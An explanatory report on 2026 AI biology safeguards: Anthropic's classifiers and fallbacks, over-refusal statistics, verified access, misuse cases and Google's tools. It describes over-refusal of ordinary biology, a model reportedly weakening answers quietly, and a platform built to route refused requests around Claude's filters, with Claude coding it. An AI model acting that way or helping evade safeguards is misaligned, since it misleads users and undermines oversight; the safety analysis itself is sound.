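A safety classifier checks every request to Fable 5. As in 2025, Anthropic trains it on data based on written rules about what to block and allow. The company now calls these rules the classifier's constitution. In a guide for developers, Anthropic says the biology classifier covers life-science content such as lab methods and molecular mechanisms, which includes a large part of ordinary biology.

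Anthropic blocks clearly harmful and dual-use content. As a safety margin, it also blocks some content that is very likely harmless but close to the boundary, because the classifier cannot place the boundary exactly and people disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. In June the margin was so wide that it covered almost all of biology.

A blocked request normally goes to a less capable model, called the fallback. Fable 5's fallback was initially Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Opus 5 that summer, it made the new model the fallback for biology. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reported that Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life-science tests but still had important limitations on long autonomous research tasks. Anthropic expects these tasks to pose the greatest biological risk.

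The fallback makes the block much milder than a refusal. A student with a factual question might not notice the difference between the two models, but a scientist who wanted Fable 5 for a week-long genomics analysis would lose much of the reason to pay for it.

### In the apps and through the API

Fallbacks work differently in Claude's apps and in developers' own programs, which call the model through its application programming interface (API). The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* with its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*.

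| | Claude apps | API |
|---|---|---|
| Default response to a blocked request | Opus answers in the same conversation | A refusal, with no answer |
| How the user finds out | A notice, and a label on the answer | A stop reason of "refusal", usually with a category such as "bio" |
| Later messages | Stay on Opus until the user switches back | Go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, if the developer has turned fallback on |
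| What the user can change | Turn off switching, so that a block pauses the conversation | Turn on fallback to Anthropic's recommended model or to as many as three chosen models |

The API returns a refusal with the same success status code as an ordinary answer, so a laboratory script that checks only for errors would miss it. A script sorting 5,000 abstracts by topic, for example, could drop the ones about viruses without anyone noticing, and the final counts would be wrong. A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished part.

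### Blocks that come from a connector

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, Claude's memory and content from connectors. If they checked only the typed message, someone could put a dangerous question in a document and ask Claude to answer it. But checking everything also means a scientist can trigger a block without asking anything about biology.

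Suppose a vaccine laboratory keeps its records in Benchling, and the laboratory manager asks Fable 5 which supplies ran out last month. One of the notebook entries describes how a colleague grew a weakened measles strain for a vaccine, with the cell type, the amount of virus and the days until harvest. Its last line notes that the culture medium has run out, which is all the manager needs. The request might then go like this:

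1. Benchling confirms that the manager may read the entry and returns its text through the connector.
2. The classifier checks the entry together with the question. It detects a method for growing a virus and blocks the request.
3. The app sends the request to Opus 5, which lists the missing supplies. The manager sees a notice that the model has changed.
4. The conversation stays on Opus 5. If the manager switches back to Fable 5, the measles entry is still in the conversation and can trigger another block.

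The manager has lost very little. A laboratory that ran the same request through the API without a fallback would get no list. The refusal includes a category and a short explanation, but no field identifying the record that caused it, so someone who had retrieved 200 entries might have to find that record by trial and error. Anthropic says that editing the message often helps, and the manager could ask for the purchasing records instead of the whole notebook.

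The earlier request to compare Benchling results with articles on AAV stability would almost certainly have fallen back in June. It might well have fallen back after August too, because the PubMed articles could introduce virology even if the notebook entries did not.

### What changed in August

Anthropic updated the classifier on 6 August and announced the change the next day. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. They had then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

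In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school or university biology, and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology, and drug and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. Anthropic still advised against using the model for professional biology research or drug development.

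Anthropic had said from the start that the block was too broad. If people asked similar questions before and after the update, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that the company later decided Fable 5 could safely answer.

In September, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% figure differently, as a drop in how often the classifiers fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This claim is narrower, because the classifiers could block fewer of those requests and still block as many research questions as before.

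The original version of the claim, that biology fallbacks fell by 85%, allows a rough estimate of the share of Fable 5's fallbacks that had been about biology. Fallbacks of all kinds reportedly fell by 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork (Anthropic's app for office tasks), 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the developer platform. If only biology fallbacks changed, dividing each of these figures by 0.85 gives biology's earlier share of fallbacks on that product.

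| Product | Reported fall in all fallbacks | Biology's estimated share before | Biology's estimated share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The estimate assumes that biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every product and that other fallbacks, such as those for cybersecurity, stayed the same. The first assumption is weaker, because people probably ask more health questions on Claude.ai than through the API. If other fallbacks did not change, biology must have accounted for at least 67% of earlier fallbacks on Claude.ai, since removing every biology fallback could not have reduced the total by more than biology's share. Most people who were blocked on Claude.ai were therefore blocked because of biology, while programmers mostly ran into other rules.

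### Why most blocks fall on harmless users

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless people if dangerous requests are rare. Anthropic gave no error rates with the August update, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one biology request in 10,000 comes from someone who intends harm, and that the classifier catches 99% of these requests and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others. Out of a million requests:

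- 100 are malicious, and the classifier blocks 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier blocks 9,999 of them.

The classifier has blocked 10,098 requests, of which 99 (about 1%) were malicious. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*), where *p* is the share of all requests that are malicious, *c* is the share of malicious requests that the classifier blocks, and *w* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks.

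Cutting wrongful blocks by 85% would leave about 1,500, and 94% of all blocks would still be on harmless requests. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 10,000.

A large number of wrongful blocks is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works badly. Whether the blocks are worthwhile depends on how much harm the 99 correct ones prevent and how much the others do. Anthropic argues that misuse of biology could be catastrophic, while a wrongly blocked user usually still gets an answer from Opus. This fallback also weakens the protection somewhat, since a malicious user gets an answer from Opus too, unless Opus's own filters stop it.

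Anthropic also says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, as of September 2026. It charges API customers for biology refusals even when the model has produced no output, and says this helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that come before any output.

Anthropic counts a dual-use request as correctly blocked whoever sends it, so its claims about false positives can be accurate even if most of the people it blocks are harmless. If a cancer researcher asks Fable 5 to design a molecule and the classifier blocks the request, the system has worked as intended, even though the researcher is harmless. Researchers using the API are also charged for the refusal.

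### Complaints and benchmark results

Some of the anger in June was about a separate rule for requests about advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to these requests, while it openly redirected questions about biology and cybersecurity. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic soon stopped hiding the restriction and promised to alert users. The article also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who complained that the model would let down people working on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Researchers who build AI models for biology could be affected by both rules.

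Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, reported that ordinary users' harmless requests had set off the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. After the August update, one person still joked that Fable 5 would not explain how babies are made.

Anthropic had expected the frustration. At launch it said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in August it called the false positives a deliberate trade-off and warned that some would remain. The 95% figure covers all users, most of whom were probably not asking about biology, so it gives little idea of how often biologists would encounter a fallback.

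Independent testers found much higher refusal rates in science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, collected their June results. Vals AI, which tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark.

The refusals made Fable 5's scores hard to interpret. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, it scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 fell to 55.56%, and from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered more than a third of the questions. Across all of Vals AI's main tests, the same change lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the effect was concentrated in a few subjects.

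The higher GPQA score is for a pair of models, and the lower one mostly reflects the classifier, so neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge. A scientist choosing a model in June needed the higher score for work in the apps and the lower score for work through an API without fallback. UK AISI, the British government's institute for AI security, has since added a setting to its testing software that sends refused questions to a fallback model.

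The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions. Laboratories with unpublished data faced the same rule. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor without this storage while it prepared a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud.

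### One laboratory question, six models

Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 also has strict biology classifiers. In September, Constantinides and Quick (2026) gave the same question to Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and four open-weight models, which have published parameters and no such classifiers (*Asking open models about molecular biology*).

The question was about preparing patient samples for sequencing. Such samples contain far more human than microbial DNA. Laboratories can add saponin, a soap-like plant compound that breaks open human cells, and then an enzyme that destroys the released DNA. The researchers asked how saponin acts on the cells and why the method works best in a high-salt solution. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist who specialises in the topic, wrote the question and graded the answers.

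Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the other models answered:

| Model | Grade at "high" effort | Grade at "max" effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 70% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% |
| Opus 5.5 | Refused | – |

The effort setting controls how much work a model puts into an answer. The best open-weight answers beat Opus 5's, but only at a higher setting than the researchers used for Opus 5. At "high", Opus 5 tied for first place, although companies may define these settings differently. The open-weight models were also much cheaper. One of the two best answers cost 5 cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5.

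The comparison used one question and one judge, and the post does not mention hiding the models' names from Quick while he graded. The comparison can't establish which model is best at molecular biology, but it is a clear example of a block on a routine diagnostic method.

The researchers used the models through an outside service, where Opus 5.5 only refused. In Anthropic's own apps, the question would by default have gone from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, which scored 75%. The refusal was therefore a bigger problem for people who build their own research tools than for people using the Claude app.

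Blocking a question provides almost no protection if a free model answers it well. That is true of this question, but it may not be true of dangerous ones, which the open-weight models might answer less well or refuse. Constantinides and Quick did not test any dangerous questions.

They also found Claude's filters inconsistent. In the same week, an Opus model refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. They thought the filters had since improved, but that Opus 5.5 was a step backwards.

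### The rules for newer models

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biology safeguards as the updated Fable 5. Anthropic had tested the new model and found it more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Fable 5.1 still sent life-science research and development questions to Opus.

Opus 5.5 made the rules harder to follow, because until then a biologist could avoid the strictest filters by choosing an Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out the difference between the two recent ones:

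| Model | What happens to a dual-use biology request in the apps |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Usually goes to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Goes to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 answers, under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |

Opus 5.5 also switches models in this way in Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench.

Anthropic's published scores help explain the change. On a 24-hour test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, scored 79.1%. It would have made little sense to restrict Mythos 5.1 and leave a model that did better on this test open to everyone.

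Fable 5.2, released in November, is again the same model as its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, and Fable's safeguards still intervene in risky areas. On a general test of scientific computing, the safeguards lowered its score by less than one percentage point, from 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 to 74.6% for Fable 5.2. For protein design, Anthropic published only the Mythos 5.2 score, 85.1%.

A virology or drug-design group that wants to avoid these switches can therefore use Opus 5, a weaker model, from the start. To use the stronger models for such work, it has to apply to Anthropic's programme for verified life-science organisations.

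## Verified access for biologists and reports of misuse, from September 2026

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to a Claude Mythos model, which answers the professional research questions that Claude Fable passes to Opus. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants. It opened Mythos 5.1 to the programme in September, and by November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

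### One model, two sets of safeguards

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, as the first Mythos and Fable models did. Anthropic designed Mythos 5.1's safeguards for professional research and development, so an approved scientist can ask it to design a protein that binds to a drug target.

All other safeguards stay in place, so an approved biologist should still expect blocks on, for example, writing software that exploits security flaws, because Anthropic has a separate programme for security teams. In its September announcement, Anthropic doesn't specify which biological requests remain off limits to approved users.

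The announcement also doesn't list what applicants have to show. OpenAI is more specific about its own trusted access for biology, asking applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe how they would use the model.

Anthropic developed the programme in partnership with the US government. At first Anthropic admitted only US organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to add others at home and abroad. The announcement doesn't make clear whether officials review individual applicants or only helped to write the rules. In November, Anthropic neither repeated the limit to US organisations on its Mythos page nor announced an end to it.

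The government already had some control over who could use these models. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). They became available again on 1 July. Anthropic says it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved.

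Protein design is one example of what approved users gain. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent the proteins it designed to two outside organisations for laboratory tests. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs bound to their target, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. On three targets, the best designs bound ten times more tightly than the best entries in competitions run by Adaptyv Bio.

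In one of those three comparisons, which involved a protein from the Nipah virus, Anthropic included only entries aimed at the same part of the protein as its own designs. An entry aimed at a different part bound about as tightly as Claude's best design. Tight binding is only the first step towards a drug.

Mythos 5.1 also rewrote the code of seven open-source biology models so that they ran 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast with identical results. On large analyses, this cut the estimated computing cost by 30–60%. The work was mostly programming, so Fable 5.1 might have been able to do some of it too.

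Anthropic charges from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, roughly half what OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Rosalind. The programme for security teams also offers fewer restrictions on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic mentions no such option for biologists on its Mythos page.

### What the safeguards cost a biologist

Judging by Anthropic's benchmark results, Fable's extra safeguards barely lower its performance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a scientific-computing test, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. That 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in such scores. Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for each model when it ran the same test in September.

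The average also includes many tasks that the safeguards don't block. Suppose the safeguards block a share *f* of the tasks, and Mythos would solve a share *m* of the blocked tasks while the fallback model solves a share *o*. Fable's score then falls by *f* × (*m* − *o*).

In the September tests, Opus 5 completed the biology tasks that Fable 5.1 blocked, and Opus 5 scored 29.0% on the whole test. If Anthropic used the same fallback in November, and the blocked tasks were about as hard as the others, then 0.7 = *f* × (75.3 − 29.0), where *f* is the share of tasks blocked. The safeguards would then have blocked about 1.5% of tasks, or one in 66.

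A virology group would have a much larger share of its work blocked. Under the same assumptions, its results would look like this:

| Share of the group's tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks | Expected score with Opus 5 as fallback |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 74.6% |
| 10% | 70.7% |
| 25% | 63.7% |
| 50% | 52.2% |
| 100% | 29.0% |

These figures are rough, because such a small gap could be mostly noise. But they show how an average loss of less than one point could mean a loss of 46 points for someone whose whole field is restricted. A Fable score for protein design would measure the difference better.

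### Thirty days of stored conversations

Approved biologists also have to let Anthropic store their work. Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default so that Anthropic can look for misuse.

The rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Until then, some organisations had zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed prompts and answers and then discarded them. According to Anthropic, the new rule affected only these organisations. Its consumer plans already stored conversations, so the rule would have changed nothing for a scientist with a personal subscription.

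Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. One account might ask for a harmless-looking part of a project on Monday, and another might ask for the next part on Thursday. A system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it can't link the two requests.

For a company with an unpublished drug candidate, the same records could reveal the molecule, its target and the failed experiments. Anthropic has promised not to train models on such data without permission, but the drug company may have promised its partners that nobody else would even hold a copy.

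On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a way to keep the monitoring without keeping the data itself. A customer that turns on all the options would use it as follows:

1. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials.
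3. If the systems find something, they alert the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Staffing may cost more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now have to review the alerts themselves. Unlike a large bank, a ten-person biotech company may not have a security team, and whoever reads its alerts would need to know enough biology to recognise a dangerous project.

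Anthropic developed the design with more than 100 customers, including many large banks, and a bank has good reason to act on an alert about a stolen password. But if a research institute's leaders have approved a dangerous project, the alert goes to that same institute, which has less reason to act on it. Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement what it would do if a customer dismissed a serious alert.

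Biologists may also have to wait longer than other customers for the new system, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. For Mythos 5.2, the interim exemption from storage covers only eligible customers in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme who already had zero retention. Anthropic will therefore probably store a life-science group's Mythos conversations for 30 days until the group gets the new system.

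### Five biology cases

On 10 September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking to fraud. The report is 154 pages long, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and five of its cases concern biology. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its own platform for biological weapons.

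| Subject | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application; Claude later edited texts about the research |
| Bird flu in mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Filters limited the researcher to two weaker models, which helped with planning and data analysis |
| Viruses related to smallpox | A state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
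| Animal venoms | A state-supported programme to develop painkillers and other drugs | Helped largely without blocks |
| Redesigned toxins | A national research programme | Helped largely without blocks, including with progress reports |

The users were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them. All five projects could have had legitimate purposes. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, which looks suspicious, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to hide unpublished results.

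The first two cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Such research can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also produce a more dangerous strain. Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird-flu researcher only limited help, because the filters had kept the work on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

The filters mostly allowed the venom and toxin work by design. On those models, Anthropic had aimed the filters at information that could help novices make known weapons, whereas these researchers were experts studying new molecules. The smallpox-related project also passed, because it explicitly aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful for making a virus more harmful.

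Press coverage made the findings sound more definite. Headlines in The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) and Fox Business both used the word "blocked", but the filters let most or all of the work through in three of the five cases. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it isn't available.

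Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos. This is only weak evidence that Fable's broad block worked, because Fable 5 had been available for only about three months and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had found. Anthropic concludes that state-linked groups are doing dual-use research and regularly evading its access rules to get help from Claude. It doesn't read the cases as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

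The case of the mosquito-borne virus supports that conclusion best. The researchers' requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for a later version, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

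The platform also used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its requests and made it harder for Anthropic to investigate. The same arrangement protects drug companies' unpublished work. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform in May, but the operator regained access within days.

### Why real credentials are not enough

Anthropic concludes from the cases that a filter can't determine a user's intent from a technical question, so it can't allow all the beneficial work and stop all the harmful work. Anthropic therefore wants to keep filters on the most dangerous content, verify who uses its models' strongest biological abilities, and store records to detect misuse. It calls trusted access the only safe way to offer those abilities.

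The first part of this argument is convincing, since the filters allowed three projects for reasons that would have applied equally to a harmless laboratory. It is less clear how much verification would add. The researchers really were scientists, and at least some worked at credible institutions, so checking their names and employers could have confirmed everything they said about themselves.

Their location would have excluded them from Anthropic's programme, but location is a poor guide to what a project involves. A scientist in the United States who proposed the same smallpox-related research, with the same aim of weakening the virus, might well be accepted, while a vaccine researcher in an excluded country would be rejected before anyone read the proposal.

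An applicant may also be honest but mistaken about the purpose of their research. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. They could have described their work truthfully on an application form without revealing what it was for.

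In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue for checking users instead of content. They say keyword filters and similar restrictions are poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose rules modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering, with research institutions vouching for their scientists and monitoring after access begins.

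Having an institution vouch for a researcher would probably work well against an impostor or a lone employee hiding a project from the rest of a laboratory, and the institution has a reputation to lose. But it provides no protection when the institution itself wants the dangerous work done. The military institute in Anthropic's first case might gladly have vouched for its researchers.

Reviewing the project would help more than checking credentials alone. If applicants have to describe their planned research, monitors can compare the description with later requests. A group approved to study painkillers would stand out if it asked about spreading a virus. This comparison requires stored records and reviewers who understand the science, so it makes the conflict over confidentiality worse.

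### Who should decide

Some of the criticism was about trust in Anthropic. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that the company's statements "cannot be verified" and that the media repeat them uncritically. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't judge whether a project was as worrying as Anthropic believed without the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. Anthropic also sells the kind of trusted access that it calls necessary, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

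Anthropic shared the findings from its first case with the affected AI companies and with government authorities, so some outsiders could examine them. It could also give the full records of a few cases to independent biosecurity experts and publish their judgement without publicly naming anyone involved.

Others want legislators to set the rules. The National contrasts the sceptic with US senator Bernie Sanders, who had recently called on Congress to stand up to big technology companies over AI. Sanders was speaking about the economy, privacy, democracy and children, and proposed no rule for biology. The platform that sent refused requests to a competitor is a stronger argument for legislation, because one company's filter achieves little when another company answers the same question. A law could require every company to apply the same checks, publish its criteria and let rejected scientists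 appeal, but it would do little about open-weight models that people run themselves.

Common rules could also make access fairer. A US-only programme shuts out foreign laboratories that work on the same diseases, and a system based on institutional backing favours well-known universities over independent researchers and small companies. If AI companies give priority to their largest customers, poorer laboratories will wait longest.

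AI companies could also base access on biosafety rules. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to meet strict standards, so a company could give all of them a clear and cheap route to a suitable model, which would help small groups with a good safety record. But the smallpox-related application in Anthropic's report also described access to high-containment facilities. Such access is much better evidence that a laboratory can handle a virus safely than of what it plans to do with the virus.

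On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Biologists outside the verification programme therefore do not know when they will get a stronger model. If Anthropic keeps giving new models to vetted organisations during the pause, the gap in access between the two groups will grow.

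## What Google, Microsoft and other providers offer scientists

Google gives biologists free skills for searching scientific databases and a system that proposes hypotheses. The safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model describes a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity teams, not biologists. Microsoft and NVIDIA mostly supply platforms and tools that work with other companies' models, and leave much of the biological safety to those companies or to the customer.

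### Google's research tools

Google launched Gemini for Science on 19 May 2026. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias announced three experimental web tools, a set of database skills and previews for large organisations. By November, Google's *Gemini for Science* product page also offered free use of Antigravity, the company's platform for AI agents.

| Offer | What it does | Who can use it | As of |
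|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis Generation | Proposes and ranks research ideas | Researchers who register; Google is opening access gradually | May 2026 |
| Computational Discovery | Writes and scores thousands of versions of a program | Researchers who register | May 2026 |
| Literature Insights | Searches papers and arranges the findings in tables | Researchers who register | May 2026 |
| Co-Scientist through Google Cloud | Proposes and ranks research ideas for companies and institutions | Selected organisations in a private preview | May 2026 |
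| Science Skills | Queries more than 30 life-science databases and tools | Anyone, though some skills need an access key | June 2026 |
| Highest usage tier of Antigravity | Raises the limits on how much agents can do | 10,000 scientists, free of charge | November 2026 |

The preview customers include the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and Bayer Crop Science. Google Cloud also announced accelerated access to Co-Scientist for all 17 US National Laboratories.

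Co-Scientist, the system behind Hypothesis Generation, is a group of Gemini agents. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a supervisor agent breaks the scientist's goal into steps. One agent proposes hypotheses, another criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a third groups similar ones to keep the search broad. The hypotheses then compete in pairs in simulated debates. Other agents combine and improve the winners and write a research proposal for the scientist to review.

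The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins a debate, and more if its opponent is highly rated. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated *d* points above its opponent should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a lead of 200 points means about a 76% chance of winning.

A high rating means that a hypothesis did well in debates between Gemini agents, but it may still be false. The agents share an underlying model, so they may miss the same errors. Google DeepMind says most of the computation goes into checking claims against literature and data. That should catch a misquoted result, but nobody has published the new part of a hypothesis yet, so it still needs an experiment.

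Co-Scientist searches the web and specialised databases such as ChEMBL and UniProt. It can also use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, but in May the company was still testing this in selected collaborations.

### Science Skills and the biology models

Science Skills is closer to the products from Anthropic and OpenAI. A scientist installs the skills in Antigravity or another agent platform, and the agent uses them to query UniProt, PubChem, ChEMBL and similar sources. Summarised Essays' *Google DeepMind Science Skills* (2026) reports that the code has an Apache 2.0 licence and a notice that it is "not an official Google product". Google nevertheless promotes the skills on its own science page. A company that plans to rely on the skills should probably find out who will fix them when a database changes.

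One skill retrieves protein structures from the AlphaFold Database. According to its instructions in Tessl's *science-skills* listing, the agent should use it only when the scientist has supplied a UniProt accession, the code that identifies a protein's database entry. If the scientist gives only a protein or gene name, the agent has to ask for the code first. This takes the scientist a minute but avoids a common mistake, because the same name can refer to proteins from several species. Tessl's security scan found no problems with the skill, but Tessl had not tested how well it works.

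The AlphaFold Database holds Google DeepMind's existing structure predictions for nearly all known proteins, but it won't include a protein that a scientist has just designed. To predict that protein's structure, the scientist needs a model such as Boltz-2 or OpenFold3, both of which Claude Science can run.

Google gives agents direct access to AlphaGenome, a model that predicts what a stretch of DNA does and how a mutation might change it. The scientist needs an access key. Agents can also search the AlphaGenome Atlas, a collection of about one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data.

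Kohli and Matias report that a Google team used Science Skills to complete an analysis in minutes instead of the usual hours, and that the analysis suggested possible mechanisms for a rare disease caused by mutations in the AK2 gene. They don't mention a laboratory test of those mechanisms.

Neither they nor Google's product page mentions a connector to an electronic lab notebook. A group that keeps its results in Benchling would therefore probably have to export them or build a connector itself.

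### Biological safeguards on Gemini 4

Google ties its safeguards to critical capability levels, which mark abilities that could cause severe harm without extra protection. In an update to its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) reserved these levels for threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026, it added a second type, tracked capability levels, for some kinds of risk.

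In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that Google had not yet reached the critical threshold (Axios, *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She also said Google would not release a model that was reaching it without suitable protections. Anthropic and OpenAI had both introduced their strictest biological safeguards a year earlier as a precaution. The companies define their thresholds differently, so these facts don't establish that Gemini was less capable in biology than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

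King was speaking before the release of Gemini 4 Argon. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September Google gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to prevent misuse by hackers. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that developers, companies, scientists and consumers could all use it. Concerns about hacking therefore delayed biologists' access by two weeks, the same as for everyone else outside that group.

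Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. Google assessed the model against both types of capability level, used outside testers and considered whether the model might deliberately underperform on the tests. It also tested how much dangerous content its safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. The protections include the model's training, safeguards that run while it answers, and monitoring of accounts after launch.

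The Fairwind Program is the only entry in the report's chapter on trusted access. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page, it offers early access to advanced models for governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies that need to defend their systems. A hospital could use the programme to protect its network, but not to give its virologists access to the models for research.

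Google's closest offering for biologists is a programme on natural outbreaks and biological threats. *Our approach to bioresilience*, published by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs on 16 July 2026, says the programme offers trusted researchers the latest Google DeepMind systems for designing vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic Labs, Google's drug-discovery company, has also set up a unit to use its drug design engine for governments and non-profits during outbreaks.

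The two companies had formed more than 15 partnerships in a year and invited more. In their announcement, they don't explain how they choose researchers or whether those researchers get answers that Gemini would withhold from the public. The programme is about outbreaks, so a cancer researcher whose question was blocked would struggle to fit into it. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, accept applications for ordinary drug discovery.

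Axios reports that Google considers this access a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public launch. A small group of known users is easier to monitor, but Anthropic's misuse cases show that relying on credentials isn't always enough.

After independent tests of Co-Scientist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Google DeepMind built classifiers that flag unethical research goals and limit unsafe information in the results. Checking the goal makes sense for a system that may work on one request for a long time, because blocking a request at the start wastes less effort. It works less well when the stated goal is harmless but the method is not. For example, Anthropic's filters passed the smallpox-related grant application because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no error rates for its classifiers.

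Google DeepMind is also trying to adapt SynthID, its method for marking AI-generated content, to biological sequences. Companies that make DNA to order could then check for risky sequences that an AI model designed. The check would presumably miss designs from any model that doesn't add the mark.

### Microsoft Discovery

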